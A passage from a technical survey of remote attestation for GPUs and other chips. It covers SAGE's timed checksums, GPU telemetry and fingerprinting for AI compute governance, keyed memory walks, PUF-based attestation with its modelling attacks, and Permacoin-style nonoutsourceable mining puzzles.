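Memory reads are harder to handle because a thread may wait 250 to 500 cycles for each one. SAGE fills the wait with shifts and additions, alternating between the GPU's two main arithmetic pipelines. The scheduler can also run other threads during the wait. An A100 can hold 64 groups of threads per SM and issue instructions from 4 of them at a time, so the scheduler can hide up to 15 cycles of waiting for each cycle of useful work in a thread. A thread therefore needs at least 17 cycles of useful work to cover a 250-cycle wait.

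The filler must be work that nobody can shorten. Adding a number to a left-shifted copy of itself multiplies it by a constant, so a long run of these additions could be replaced by one multiplication. SAGE alternates left and right shifts to prevent this. Ivanov and colleagues still expect shortcuts to exist for some long or poorly chosen sequences, so they break the sequences up with random memory reads. They argue that a shortcut would take more work than it saves, which is weaker than a proof. They suggest Gligor and Woo's method for provable guarantees but leave adapting it to GPUs for future work.

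An attacker could also run an altered program while computing the checksum over an intact copy elsewhere in memory. To prevent this, the SAGE program overwrites the shift amount in one of its own instructions on each pass through the loop, using a value taken from the current checksum. An attacker who used two copies would have to keep changing both.

NVIDIA publishes little about the A100's native instructions, so Ivanov and colleagues had to decode the format and write their own code generator. Its output ran about 230% faster than the same code from NVIDIA's assembler at its highest optimisation setting. If a designer had used only the standard tools, an attacker with the faster code would have had most of the running time to spare.

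### Establishing a key afterwards

Once the GPU has passed, SAGE gives it and the verifier a shared key, so that nobody can take over the connection between them. The verifier runs in an enclave on the same machine's main processor. The protocol relies on a brief period when only the verifier and the GPU that computed the checksum can know it. H below is a hash function, and *g* and *p* are public numbers.

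1. The verifier picks a secret *a* and computes *v*₀ = *g*^*a* mod *p*, *v*₁ = H(*v*₀) and *v*₂ = H(*v*₁). It sends *v*₂ and starts the clock.
2. The GPU uses *v*₂ as the seed and computes the checksum *c*. It picks a random *r* and computes *w*₀ = H(*c*, *r*), *w*₁ = H(*w*₀) and *w*₂ = H(*w*₁). It returns *w*₂ with a MAC that uses *c* as its key.
3. The verifier checks the time and stops if the answer is late.
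4. The verifier reveals *v*₁. The GPU picks a secret *b* and sends *w*₁ and *g*^*b* mod *p*, with a MAC keyed by *w*₀.
5. The verifier reveals *v*₀ and the GPU reveals *r*. Each side checks that the other's values fit the hashes it received earlier.
6. Both compute the shared key *g*^(*ab*) mod *p*.

An attacker who works out *c* after the deadline is too late, because the GPU has already committed to *w*₂. The GPU's random numbers have to be truly random, since the attacker knows the whole program. SAGE gets them from the unpredictable results of many threads changing the same memory at once, which takes about 8 milliseconds for 256 bits. Ivanov and colleagues checked the protocol with Tamarin, an automated proof tool, on the assumption that the checksum is a short-lived secret.

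This key is new in every session and says nothing about the chip's history, so it cannot serve as an identity key.

### SAGE's measured times

Ivanov and colleagues tested four versions of the checksum on an A100. They also measured how long a server processor from AMD or Intel takes to compute the expected answer.

| Version | Average time on the A100 | Share of peak speed | Time to check, AMD / Intel |
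|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, no self-modifying code | 0.4941 s | 99% | 21.6 s / 102 s |
| Reference with one added instruction | 0.4977 s | 98% | 21.6 s / 102 s |
| Self-modifying code | 0.1309 s | 75% | 9.99 s / 47.0 s |
| Self-modifying code with an inner loop | 12.40 s | 100% | 497 s / 2,337 s |

The added instruction does nothing, so it represents the smallest change an attacker could make to the loop. It slowed the checksum by 0.7%. The detection threshold was 0.4964 seconds, 2.5 standard deviations above the average for honest runs, and the minimum time Ivanov and colleagues report for the altered version was 0.4966 seconds. The threshold wrongly rejects about one honest run in 200, and the verifier then repeats the test.

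Ivanov and colleagues ran this experiment without the self-modifying code, which the full design needs to defend against the two-copy attack. On the A100, a rewritten instruction takes effect only after the program pushes the old one out of the instruction cache. That requires a loop of 8,342 instructions, compared with 428 in the reference version. The GPU then loses a quarter of its capacity waiting for instructions, and one extra instruction makes a much smaller difference to the total time. The inner loop brings the GPU back to full speed, but checking the answer then takes between 8 and 39 minutes, which they considered impractical. They thought NVIDIA could solve the problem by adding an instruction to clear the cache.

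The checksum's coverage of memory is less certain than its timing. For 2.5 million reads across a region of 524,288 words, the paper calculates a 0.85% chance of missing a given word and calls it negligible. At that rate, about one test in 118 would miss a single changed word, although repeating the test with a new seed would nearly always catch it. Elsewhere the paper gives the region's size as 524,288 bytes, which is a quarter as many words and would make the chance far smaller.

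### Whom SAGE trusts

SAGE protects the user of a machine from a remote attacker who controls its software. It assumes that the GPU, the main processor, their firmware and Intel's SGX enclave are trustworthy. The verifier must also know the GPU's model, number of cores, memory layout and clock speed, which Ivanov and colleagues consider practical when the user or a trusted cloud provider manages the hardware. The preprint of *SAGE* a year earlier (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) assumed that the GPU's driver was trustworthy and that the attacker could have physical access to the machine but could not physically attack the GPU chip. An owner who wants to deceive a regulator can change the hardware, which the final version assumes an attacker cannot do.

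Such an owner could forward the seed to another GPU. SAGE tests the fastest GPU in a machine first and keeps it busy while testing the others. To detect forwarding to another machine, SAGE relies on the extra network delay, and Ivanov and colleagues propose shortening the checksum until the slack in the deadline is smaller than that delay.

The reference version has about 2.3 milliseconds of slack, enough for a round trip to an identical A100 more than 200 kilometres away. A 10% faster GPU would save another 45 milliseconds. To expose a 10% faster GPU in a neighbouring server, with a round trip of 3 microseconds, the checksum would have to finish in about 33 microseconds. SAGE's fastest version takes about 4,000 times as long. Forwarding the seed adds only one round trip, however many reads the checksum makes, because the other GPU needs nothing more from the first.

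### GPU tests from 2026

Newer work addresses regulators who cannot trust the machine's owner. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) assumes that neither the host computer nor the GPU can be trusted. Its tests are meant to measure how busy a GPU is, without identifying the software it runs. The timed challenges include a search for an input with an unusually low hash, a long series of squarings that must be done in order, and large matrix multiplications that suit the GPU's tensor cores. Another test hashes data that should be in the GPU's own memory, and takes longer if the data is elsewhere.

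The challenger sends fresh random values in each round, averages the response times over many rounds and accepts if the average is below a limit. An ordinary processor or a small GPU would be too slow to pass, but a second GPU of the same model would be fast enough. Because only the average counts, an owner could also make up for some slow rounds with fast ones. Monfared and colleagues present the measurements as heuristic indicators of use, not proofs.

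In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) try to identify the individual chip by small manufacturing differences instead of an identity key, which they worry an owner could extract. Threads, one in each SM, race to read and increment a shared counter, and their order of arrival varies from GPU to GPU. The seed determines which threads take part and how long each one waits, so a new seed produces a new fingerprint. The manufacturer would record fingerprints for many seeds before selling the chip, and the verifier would later ask for one of them.

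Tee and Happel ran the test on 24 NVIDIA H200 GPUs with two seeds, ten times for each combination. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match of two runs identified it every time. This is good evidence that GPUs of the same model differ measurably. Tee and Happel say they still need to test many more chips, the effects of temperature, transport and age, and whether an owner could simulate a GPU's answers.

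Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so speedups are a problem here too. An owner who made the run 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of about 2,900 kilometres. The verifier also should not reuse a seed, which limits the supply. At eight recorded runs per seed, as in the experiment, 1,000 seeds would take more than six hours of each chip's time before sale.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, measure how long each SM takes to reach different regions of memory. The map was very stable, with a typical variation of 0.09 clock cycles on an RTX 5090 over six hours at full load. It also differs between types of chip. An H200 splits into two halves of 66 SMs, with a delay of 31 cycles between them, while an older V100 shows no split. They tested identity by comparing an RTX 5090 with an RTX PRO 6000, which are different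 products. For the harder task of telling apart two GPUs of the same model, they rely on earlier research.

An owner who controls the host can record a map of this kind once and return the same numbers from any machine. Tee and Happel added seeds to their test for this reason. Alpay and Alpay argue that the map stops an owner from using a different GPU as a proxy, because the proxy has a different map, but they describe the certificate as a check on cooperative hosts.

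### What a public seed leaves open

In an unkeyed checksum, the owner has access to the seed, the program and the memory contents. Every A100 that runs SAGE's checksum on the same seed must return the same number, or the verifier would have nothing to compare the answer with. A correct and timely reply shows that the work was done by some device at least as fast as an A100 and close enough on the network to respond in time. It doesn't show whether that device was the registered chip or another one beside it.

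Signing the checksum with an identity key would only turn the test into compute-then-sign. The timed walk already has the structure that key binding needs, with millions of short dependent steps, but it lacks an input that only one chip can supply, such as a secret that affects every read.

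## Put a hardware secret into every memory access

A memory checksum becomes specific to one chip if every read depends on a secret inside that chip. In the pseudocode for the unkeyed checksum, this requires one change, to the line that updates the random number R:

```
keyed_checksum(seed, N):
    C = seed
    R = seed
    repeat N times:
        R = next_random(R xor F(C))
        address = (R + C) mod M
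        C = rotate(C + (memory[address] xor R))
    return C
```

F is a function that only the registered chip can compute. The device needs F(C) to find the next address, and it needs the word at that address to compute the next C. In a split prover, the fast device B has to send C to the key-holding device A and wait for F(C) at every step, even if B has a complete copy of the memory.

### A walk through eight cells

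This small example leaves out R and the rotation. The memory has eight cells, and F is a secret table inside the chip. Each step reads the word at address F(C) and adds it to C, modulo 8.

| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word in the cell with this number | 3 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| F of this number (secret) | 5 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

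The verifier sends the starting value C = 5, and the chip takes three steps.

1. F(5) is 3. Cell 3 holds 4, so C becomes 5 + 4 = 9, which is 1 modulo 8.
2. F(1) is 2. Cell 2 holds 1, so C becomes 2.
3. F(2) is 7. Cell 7 holds 5, so C becomes 7, which is the answer.

Someone who knows the starting value and all eight words, but not F, cannot tell which cell to read first. The cells hold eight different words, so C could have any value from 0 to 7 after the first step, and they cannot tell which cell to read second either. A chip with a different secret table would read other cells and usually return a different answer. For example, if its table gave F(5) = 0, F(0) = 4 and F(7) = 1, it would read cells 0, 4 and 1 and return 5.

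The example is too small to be secure. A guess is right one time in eight, and device B could request the whole secret row in a single message before starting. A real design needs a long checksum and an F with far too many possible inputs to list during the test.

### Three places for the secret

The design with the least overhead uses the key once. The chip computes a secret seed *s* = F(*x*₀) from the verifier's random value, and *s* then starts an ordinary public walk. This fails against a split prover because device A can compute *s* and send it to device B, which can then run the walk without the key.

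Using the secret repeatedly does not keep the work on the chip if the memory contents never affect the secret's output. *Security layers and related services within the Horizon Europe NEUROPULS project* (Pavanello, Marchand and colleagues, 2023) describes an attestation protocol for a neural-network accelerator that computes with light. A secret optical circuit turns the verifier's challenge into a response, which seeds the sequence of memory addresses. The circuit then turns each response into the next one, and the chip hashes each response together with a piece of memory. Since the responses never depend on the memory contents, the chip can generate them all without reading the memory and stream them to another machine that has a copy of it. The circuit is meant to run at 5 gigabits per second or more, and a 10-gigabit network connection could carry a 5-gigabit stream. The protocol was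 meant to detect altered memory in small devices, and the paper reports no measurements of it.

A keyed function called at every step prevents this if its input depends on the last memory read. The function could be a MAC with a key wired into the chip, which gives exact outputs. The designer can also derive a new key for each test, as long as software outside the root of trust can't read it. Otherwise, the key becomes a one-time seed, with the weakness described above.

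The remaining option is a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose responses depend on tiny manufacturing differences and so vary from chip to chip. A PUF suits cheap devices that an attacker might open, because the chip does not have to store a key. But the responses are slightly noisy, and an attacker may be able to learn the circuit's behaviour.

| Where the secret enters | What B needs from A | Exchanges in *N* steps | Main weakness |
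|---|---|---|---|
| Seed derived once | The seed | 1 | B can finish alone |
| Keyed function at every step | Each output in turn | *N* | Needs a stored key and a very fast circuit |
| PUF at every step | Each response in turn | *N*, or none if the owner can model the PUF | Noise and modelling |

### A PUF inside the checksum loop

Schulz, Wachsmann and Sadeghi (2011), in *Lightweight Remote Attestation using Physical Functions*, proposed adding a PUF to existing software attestation so that a compromised device could not hand the checksum to a more powerful helper. They adapted SCUBA, a scheme for wireless sensors. SCUBA updates a 16-bit random number *r* by a fixed formula and derives the next address from it. The new version mixes the last PUF response *y* into that update:

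*r* ← *r* + (*r*² ∨ 5) ⊕ *y* mod 2¹⁶

Here ∨ is bitwise "or" and ⊕ is exclusive-or. The PUF takes the current checksum as its input, so the memory reads and the PUF responses depend on each other.

To save time, the PUF works on one checksum value while the software computes the next, and its response affects the address one step later. This overlap also helps a split prover, because device B can compute a step while it waits for a response. Each round trip then covers two steps, so the average delay is half a round trip per step.

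Schulz and colleagues based their security estimate on how much data a helper would have to exchange. SCUBA's published prototype completed 40,000 steps in 2.87 seconds on a small sensor computer, so a PUF would have to answer about 14,000 times per second. They assumed a helper would exchange a 160-bit checksum and a 20-bit response at every step, about 7 million bits in all. The sensor's radio and cable together could carry 365 kilobits per second, so the transfer would add 19.26 seconds.

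In one version of the design, the software shortens the checksum to 20 bits before giving it to the PUF. The helper could do this itself and send only the 20 bits, which would cut the added time to about 4.4 seconds. With one-bit responses, which Schulz and colleagues also considered, it would be about 2.3 seconds. The split would still nearly double the running time, but the margin would be much smaller than 19 seconds. Their estimate leaves out the delay of each exchange, though. At a millisecond per round trip, 40,000 steps would add another 20 seconds.

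The input is shortened because the verifier may have to record the PUF's responses in advance, and a table for the full-length input would be too large to store. The shorter input also lets a helper request all 2²⁰ responses in bulk, as in the eight-cell example. To stop the owner from preparing this table before the test, the verifier sends a fresh offset that selects a new part of the PUF's input range. Schulz and colleagues calculated that reading the table at 14,000 responses per second would take 74.85 seconds, far longer than the test allows. But that is only about 26 times as long as the honest test takes, so this defence fails if the owner can read the PUF more than about 26 times as fast as the checksum does.

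They had no prototype, and noted that nobody had designed or evaluated PUFs for such fast access. For slow PUFs, they suggested a fast keyed function in hardware that takes a new seed from the PUF every few steps. With two PUFs that each respond 200 times per second, the seed would change every 35 steps, or 2.5 milliseconds. Anyone who could read the temporary seed would then need only one exchange per 35 steps.

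Dries Schellekens found a flaw in an optional part of the original scheme, which used the final checksum as an encryption key. Because a PUF's answers stay the same over time, an attacker could record the encrypted messages, take over the device's software later, replay the old challenge to the same PUF and recover the key. Schulz and colleagues replaced this with a key exchange in which the checksum only authenticates the two sides.

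### PUFatt

Kong, Koushanfar and colleagues (2014), in *PUFatt*, made the idea more concrete by building a PUF from a processor's arithmetic logic units (ALUs), the parts that do additions. Processors usually have several ALUs, and the PUF circuit gives two of them the same two numbers at the same instant. For each bit of the sum, a small circuit called an arbiter records which ALU finished first, and these records form the response. The ALUs have the same design, so small manufacturing differences determine which one finishes first. The timing also depends on the numbers added, because carries travel from one bit position to the next. Two new processor instructions switch the ALUs into and out of PUF mode.

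The attestation protocol runs as follows.

1. The verifier sends a random PUF challenge *x* and a random starting checksum *r*, and starts the clock.
2. The chip applies its PUF to *x* and obtains *z*.
3. The checksum program reads a word of memory, mixes it and *z* into *r*, and produces the next *x*.
4. The chip repeats steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times and returns the final *r*.
5. The verifier repeats the calculation with a copy of the memory and a model of the PUF, recorded at the factory, and checks the answer and the time.

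Each step waits for the PUF before it continues, so a split prover loses a full round trip every time.

Because the PUF's responses vary slightly, the chip computes 26 bits of helper data from each 32-bit response, and the verifier uses this data to adjust its own prediction to match the chip's uncorrected response. The chip then XORs eight responses into one 32-bit output *z* to hide the raw responses from anyone trying to model the circuit.

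Kong and colleagues simulated a 32-bit version and built a 16-bit version on two FPGAs, which are chips with reconfigurable circuits. They compared different chips' responses to the same challenge, which should differ in half the bits. They also compared a single chip's repeated responses to the same challenge, which should be identical.

| Comparison | Simulated, 32-bit | Built, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
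| Different chips, raw responses | 35.9% of bits differ | 18.8% |
| Different chips, combined outputs | 44.6% | 41.3% |
| Same chip, raw responses | 11.3% | 18.6% |

Kong and colleagues considered the two sets of results consistent, but in the hardware, two raw responses from one chip differed almost as much as responses from two different chips. This is weak evidence that the circuit can identify a chip. The combined outputs look better, but exclusive-or also raises the error rate. If each raw bit is wrong 11.3% of the time, the exclusive-or of eight independent bits is wrong about 44% of the time, so the scheme depends entirely on error correction. They report no time for a complete attestation.

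To defend against an outside helper, the scheme assumes that a processor can read its own PUF much faster than its external connections can carry the challenges and responses, so a helper that uses the PUF remotely will lack at least one response at the deadline. That assumption is reasonable for a sensor with a slow radio. In a data centre, any network port could carry the traffic in Schulz and colleagues' example, which is only 2.5 megabits per second. The helper would lose time only to network delay. With a 3-microsecond round trip at every step, 40,000 steps would add 0.12 seconds to a 2.87-second test, and a helper that was 5% faster could make up for it.

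PUFatt also defends against overclocking, in which the owner speeds up the processor to make time for extra work. The PUF uses the processor's clock, so if the clock cycle becomes too short, the arbiters record their results too early and the answer is wrong. The designer has to set the normal clock speed close to the speed at which this happens. The defence limits the speed of the chip that contains the PUF, but not the speed of an outside helper.

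### Controlled PUFs and certified execution

In *PUFatt*, any program that can switch on PUF mode can query the PUF. Gassend, Clarke and colleagues (2002), in *Controlled Physical Unknown Functions*, had proposed restricting that access. Users can reach a controlled PUF only through an algorithm physically bound to it. The aim was "certified execution", which produces a certificate proving that a specific computation ran on a specific chip and gave a particular result. They had in mind projects such as SETI@home, in which volunteers lend computing power and could return made-up results.

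An open PUF cannot provide such a certificate. Suppose Alice knows one challenge and its response, and wants to run a program on Bob's computer. She sends the program with the challenge, expecting the chip to authenticate the result with a MAC keyed by the response. Oscar intercepts the message, gets the response from the PUF and uses it to compute a valid MAC for a false result.

The remedy is to make the secret depend on the program. If *f* is the PUF and *h* a hash function, a program that supplies a challenge receives only

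secret = *h*(*h*(program), *f*(challenge))

Oscar's program has a different hash, so it receives a different secret. Alice knows the response *f*(challenge), so she can compute the secret herself. The chip runs her program, obtains the secret, and returns the result with a MAC that she can check. A second operation gives users new challenges and responses but does not let them choose the challenge, so Oscar cannot request the response to Alice's challenge.

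Certified execution uses the PUF only once, at the end, as compute-then-sign does. To prevent a split, the chip gives the secret only to Alice's program, which authenticates only the result it has computed itself. Device A would therefore have to run the whole program to produce a valid certificate. This works only if the chip executes programs privately and correctly, which Gassend and colleagues assume. It needs no deadline, but the whole computation has to fit on the protected chip.

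They also mentioned a version in which a faster, insecure chip does the computation while code on the secure chip supervises it "in a highly interactive way", but they did not describe a protocol for it. This is close to a split prover that the verifier has permitted, and the interaction would have to serve the same purpose as keyed steps in a timed test. In *Design and Implementation of the AEGIS Single-Chip Secure Processor*, Suh, O'Donnell and colleagues later built the self-contained kind of chip on FPGAs, using a PUF to protect secrets and program execution.

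### Machine-learning models of the PUF

An owner who can predict the PUF's responses has in effect extracted the key, so the timing test no longer detects a split.

Many fast PUFs are easy to model because they have few internal parameters. In an arbiter PUF, two signals race through *N* stages, and each challenge bit determines whether their paths cross at that stage. Fei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks*, give the response as

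response = sign(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w_N**x_N*)

The *x* values follow from the challenge, and each *w* is the fixed delay difference at one stage. A 64-stage PUF has 2⁶⁴ possible challenges but only 64 unknown numbers, which a simple learning algorithm can estimate from example challenges and their responses. A large set of challenges therefore does not make a PUF unpredictable, as *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) warns.

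Designers have responded with more complicated circuits, often without lasting success. The Interpose PUF was published in 2018 and broken in 2020, and a feed-forward design from 2020 was broken in 2024. Fei and colleagues note that researchers studying PUF protocols usually assume resistance to such attacks without testing it. They propose directly estimating how much the known responses reveal about an unknown one, so the result does not depend on current learning algorithms.

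PUFatt relies on its exclusive-or stage for protection. Becker (2014), in *On the Pitfalls of using Arbiter-PUFs as Building Blocks*, showed that machine learning can succeed even when an attacker sees only heavily disguised responses. One of the protocols he attacked used the same general method of error correction as PUFatt, in which the device publishes helper data about its noisy response. Becker also modelled a commercial identification tag that combines four arbiter PUFs by exclusive-or. He collected the 1,024 challenges and responses he needed in 172 milliseconds and computed the model in a few seconds on a laptop. The supplier's test software accepted his software clone as genuine. These attacks targeted other circuits, so they do not prove that the ALU PUF is equally weak. But an owner can query a chip for months, and the verifier's own model of the ALU PUF is just a table of gate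 delays.

Restricting access to a PUF makes it harder for an attacker to model. Gassend and colleagues suggested hashing the challenge before it reaches the PUF, so that an attacker cannot choose convenient inputs, and hashing the response afterwards. The attacker then sees neither the input nor the output of the physical circuit, although any published helper data still reveals something about the output. The hashing adds time to every step.

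Key binding is safer if the chip uses the PUF only at startup, to reconstruct a secret key, and then calls an ordinary keyed function at every step. A learning algorithm can't learn anything useful from that function's outputs. However, the chip then holds one digital key while it runs, which Gassend and colleagues wanted to avoid because an attacker who reads that key has broken the device. A timing test already depends on the owner being unable to extract the key, so this adds no new assumption.

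### Unstable responses

In a dependent chain, one wrong PUF response sends the walk to the wrong address and makes every later value wrong. The PUF therefore has to be much more reliable than in ordinary identification, where the verifier can accept a response with a few wrong bits.

Kong and colleagues report a failure rate of 1.53 in 10 million after error correction, which they call sufficient for most practical applications. If that rate applies to each response, a 40,000-step test with eight responses per step would reject about one honest chip in 20. Rejecting only one in 100 would require fewer than one failure in 32 million responses.

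The reported rate may also be too optimistic. It relies on an error-correcting code that, according to the paper, can repair up to 16 wrong bits in 32. Any two of the code's valid words differ in at least 16 places, which guarantees that it can repair only up to 7 errors. If errors were independent and occurred at the simulated average rate, about 2% of responses would have more than 7 errors, and even a 100-step test would almost never succeed.

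The verifier also needs helper data to reconstruct the answer. At 26 bits per response, 40,000 steps would produce about a megabyte of it, but the published protocol shows only the final checksum being sent back. The helper data also reveals 26 bits about each 32-bit response, leaving at most 6 bits unknown. *PUFatt* combines eight responses, which could make up for this loss, but the loss matters in general. *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (Li and Merchant, 2026) surveyed 37 designs that get PUF responses from existing hardware and found that few studies measure how much secrecy remains after error correction.

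Their survey also shows that few PUFs are fast enough to query at every step. PUFs based on memory timing take about 3 to 90 milliseconds per response, so 40,000 steps would take at least two minutes, and a 3-microsecond round trip would add almost nothing to each step. PUFs based on processing circuits respond in microseconds. One of them, G-PUF, uses the errors that a GPU makes in matrix multiplication when its clock runs too fast. Responses from different GPUs differed in 56% of bits, compared with 10% for repeated responses from the same GPU. But Li and Merchant conclude that nobody has demonstrated this class of PUF on unmodified commercial processors. They exclude PUFatt from their survey because it needs added arbiters.

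Reconstructing a key at start-up also reduces the noise problem, because the chip has to correct the PUF's errors only once and can take as long as it needs. All later outputs are exact.

### Memory small enough to copy

Keyed addresses still work when device B holds a complete copy of the memory. A copy on device A, next to the key, is a more serious problem. SCUBA's 16-bit random numbers can select at most 65,536 locations, which would fit in the memory of almost any small processor. If device A has such a processor, it can do the whole walk without help, and the owner can use the accelerator for something else or sell it.

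The usual reply is to test a larger memory by having the accelerator fill it with fresh pseudorandom data, generated so that recomputing a word is slower than reading it. Capacity alone is weak evidence that a GPU did the work, since an ordinary server can hold as much data. A single walk through the data does not favour the GPU either, because each read takes roughly 0.2 to 0.35 microseconds on an A100, while an ordinary server processor can read its main memory in about 0.1 microseconds.

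A GPU is better at making many reads at once. An A100 can read up to about 2,000 gigabytes per second, several times as much as a typical server processor. A test with thousands of simultaneous walks would use this advantage, but the keyed function would have to compute addresses as fast as the memory can serve reads. At 32 bytes per read, full speed requires more than 60 billion keyed addresses per second.

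The physical alternative is to make the memory part of the secret. Gassend, van Dijk and colleagues note in *Controlled Physical Random Functions and Applications* that a chip's results are easier to trust if its memory and processor are on the same device and both affect the PUF's responses. Some PUFs already use the memory itself, by reading it faster than the specification allows. Some cells then return wrong values, and the pattern of errors varies from one memory chip to another. Copying the contents to other memory does not copy this pattern. But each response takes 3 milliseconds or more, so the chip could take such a reading only occasionally, and a single reading at the start would be another one-time seed.

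## Sign or authenticate every step of the computation

A chip can also sign every intermediate result with its identity key and use the signature to select the next input. The verifier needs only the public key to check these signatures, whereas it needs a copy of the secret or a model of the PUF to check a secret memory walk.

The chain starts from the verifier's random value *x*₀, and each step computes

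σᵢ = Sign(*x*ᵢ)

*x*ᵢ₊₁ = G(*x*ᵢ, H(σᵢ))

Sign uses the key inside the root of trust, G is the heavy computation, and H is a hash function. The hash is included because a signature has a fixed mathematical format and, unlike the output of a pseudorandom function, does not look random.

As with any keyed step, the signature has to be an input to the heavy computation. Otherwise, device B could finish the computation and then have device A sign all the intermediate results in one batch, even if each signature also covered the previous one.

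Researchers developed signed chains of this kind for cryptocurrency mining, to discourage miners from handing their work to large companies.

### Permacoin

Bitcoin miners compete to find an input with an unusually low hash, and about every ten minutes one of them wins newly created coins. The hashes have no other use. *Permacoin* (Miller, Juels and colleagues, 2014) proposed that miners should instead store pieces of a large public archive, such as the print collection of the Library of Congress. The archive would survive disasters better if its pieces were spread across many places, so the design encourages miners to keep their pieces on their own equipment rather than in a shared cloud.

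Each miner has a public key *pk*, which determines the segments of the archive to store, and a private key *sk*, which the miner needs to spend any winnings. To enter the lottery, the miner picks a random string *s* and runs a chain of *k* steps:

```
sig[0] = 0
r[1] = u[H(puz, pk, s) mod L]
for i = 1 to k:
    segment = F[r[i]]
    h[i] = H(puz, pk, sig[i-1], segment)
    sig[i] = Sign(sk, h[i])
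    r[i+1] = u[H(puz, pk, sig[i]) mod L]
```

F is the archive, *puz* is the current puzzle, which is the same for all miners, and *u* lists the positions of the miner's L segments. (The published version omits the lookup in *u* from the last line, apparently by mistake.) The miner must read a step's segment before signing that step, and must sign it to find out which segment comes next. The ticket contains the segments, the signatures and short proofs that the segments belong to the archive. Anyone can use it to replay the chain, checking a signature at each point where the miner signed.

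A miner who keeps the key at home and the segments in the cloud needs one network round trip per step. Miller and colleagues estimate that a step takes 45 microseconds on a home computer with a solid-state drive, and that a typical regional internet round trip takes 45 milliseconds. A chain of 6,000 steps therefore takes about 0.27 seconds with local storage and 4.5 minutes with remote storage.

A miner could also have a cloud server do the computing but withhold part of the private key from it. In Permacoin this key is a long list of random strings, and a server that lacks half of them has to contact the miner *k*/2 times per chain on average, so the two form a split prover with the same delay.

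Delay is a weaker deterrent in mining than in a timed test. A miner can run many chains at once, so waiting wastes little computing time. The loss comes from chains that the miner abandons when somebody else wins the round. In the paper's model, the expected cost of a finished chain is

*c*(1 − *p*^*k*) / ((1 − *p*)*p*^*k*)

where *c* is the cost of one step and *p* is the chance that nobody else wins during that step. With 45-millisecond steps and ten-minute rounds, a 6,000-step chain costs only 26% more than it would without interruptions. At 13,334 steps, the round trips take as long as an average round, which Miller and colleagues said would make remote storage infeasible, but by their formula the extra cost is still only 72%. A verifier who set a deadline of one second would get much more out of the same chain, because the remote version takes a thousand times as long as the local one.

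Permacoin also relies on the price of bandwidth. The next table converts the paper's estimates, for 64-byte segments at 2013 prices, into the cost of a billion steps.

| Where the segments are | What the miner pays for | Cost of a billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| Local SSD | Computer, SSD and electricity | $0.21 |
| Amazon's EC2 cloud | Virtual machine and data transfer | $839 |
| Free cloud storage | Computer, electricity and bandwidth | $0.40 |
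| Free cloud storage | Computer and electricity only | $0.09 |

Remote storage is cheaper than a local SSD only if the miner gets the bandwidth free. If the miner has to pay for bandwidth, short chains are enough, and they keep the proof small for the other participants, who all have to check the winning ticket. For a 20-step chain and a 20-terabyte archive, the proof is about 20 kilobytes and takes 6 milliseconds to check. At the same size per step, a 6,000-step proof would be about 6 megabytes, thirty times the size of an average Bitcoin block at the time.

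Ordinary signatures were too slow for the design. Miller and colleagues wanted at least half of each miner's spending to go on storage, and estimated that with RSA, a widely used signature scheme, each step would have to add half a megabyte to the proof to meet that target. They instead used a hash-based scheme, in which the miner has a list of secret strings and signs a message by revealing the strings that the message's hash selects. The public key is the root of a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes that commits the miner to the whole list.

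This is fast, but each signature reveals part of the private key. A *k*-step chain reveals *k* of the key's slightly more than 2*k* strings, so a device B that took part in several chains would learn almost all of them. That suits Permacoin, whose designers want a hired server to end up with the key, but an AI chip could not use the scheme with a permanent identity key.

### Puzzles that let a hired worker steal the reward

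Delay does not stop a miner from giving a cloud company both the segments and the key. Permacoin relies on the risk that the company could then take the winnings. *Nonoutsourceable Scratch-Off Puzzles to Discourage Bitcoin Mining Coalitions* (Miller, Shi and colleagues, 2015) turned this threat of theft into a general defence against mining pools, in which one operator directs the work of many miners and shares out the rewards. The largest pool, GHash.IO, reached 51% of Bitcoin's computing power twice in 2014, according to Bitslog's *Theoretical and Practical Nonoutsourceable Puzzles* (2014).

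Bitcoin mining pools can work among strangers because a worker can prove to the pool operator that the work benefits only the operator. The worker reports hashes that nearly meet the winning target. Each is computed over the operator's public key, and nobody can reuse that work with another key. With a nonoutsourceable puzzle, the operator no longer has this assurance.

Miller (2016), in *Provable Security for Cryptocurrencies*, gives the definition. An outsourcing protocol is any arrangement in which an operator gets the winning chances of a certain amount of work while doing less than that amount personally. A puzzle is weakly nonoutsourceable if, for every such arrangement, a dishonest worker could do all of the following:

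- finish in little more time than an honest worker;
- obtain a winning ticket that pays the worker, with at least a fixed fraction of the arrangement's normal chance of winning;
- appear to the operator exactly like an honest worker.

The construction uses the same kind of key as Permacoin:

1. The miner generates a list of random strings and builds a Merkle tree over them.
2. The miner picks a random nonce and hashes it with the puzzle and the root of the tree. The hash selects *q* strings.
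3. The miner hashes those strings, together with their proofs from the tree. If the result is below the target, the nonce wins. Otherwise, the miner tries another.
4. To claim the reward, the miner hashes the payment instructions, which selects 4*q*′ strings not used in the winning attempt, and reveals any *q*′ of them.

To test nonces alone, a worker needs a large share of the strings. A worker with a third of them will have about a third of those selected in the final step. That is more than the required quarter, so the worker can almost certainly redirect the payment. A worker with fewer strings has to abandon most attempts or keep asking the operator for help. Miller proves that if the operator does less than a share η of the effective work, a thief can win at least (1 − η)/2 times as often as the honest arrangement would. If the operator does less than 10% of that work, a thief can win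 at least 45% as often.

The theft may leave evidence, though. An operator could tell each worker to begin every nonce with an agreed prefix, which would then appear in a stolen ticket. In Permacoin, a thief has to publish the victim's public key, so the victim can race to claim the reward first and can later prove the theft. A strongly nonoutsourceable puzzle removes this evidence by letting the winner publish a zero-knowledge proof that a winning ticket exists, without revealing the ticket. *Strongly Nonoutsourceable Scratch-Off Puzzles in Blockchain* (2023) found that no existing proposal could provide this strong version in practice.

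### Why Ergo dropped the requirement

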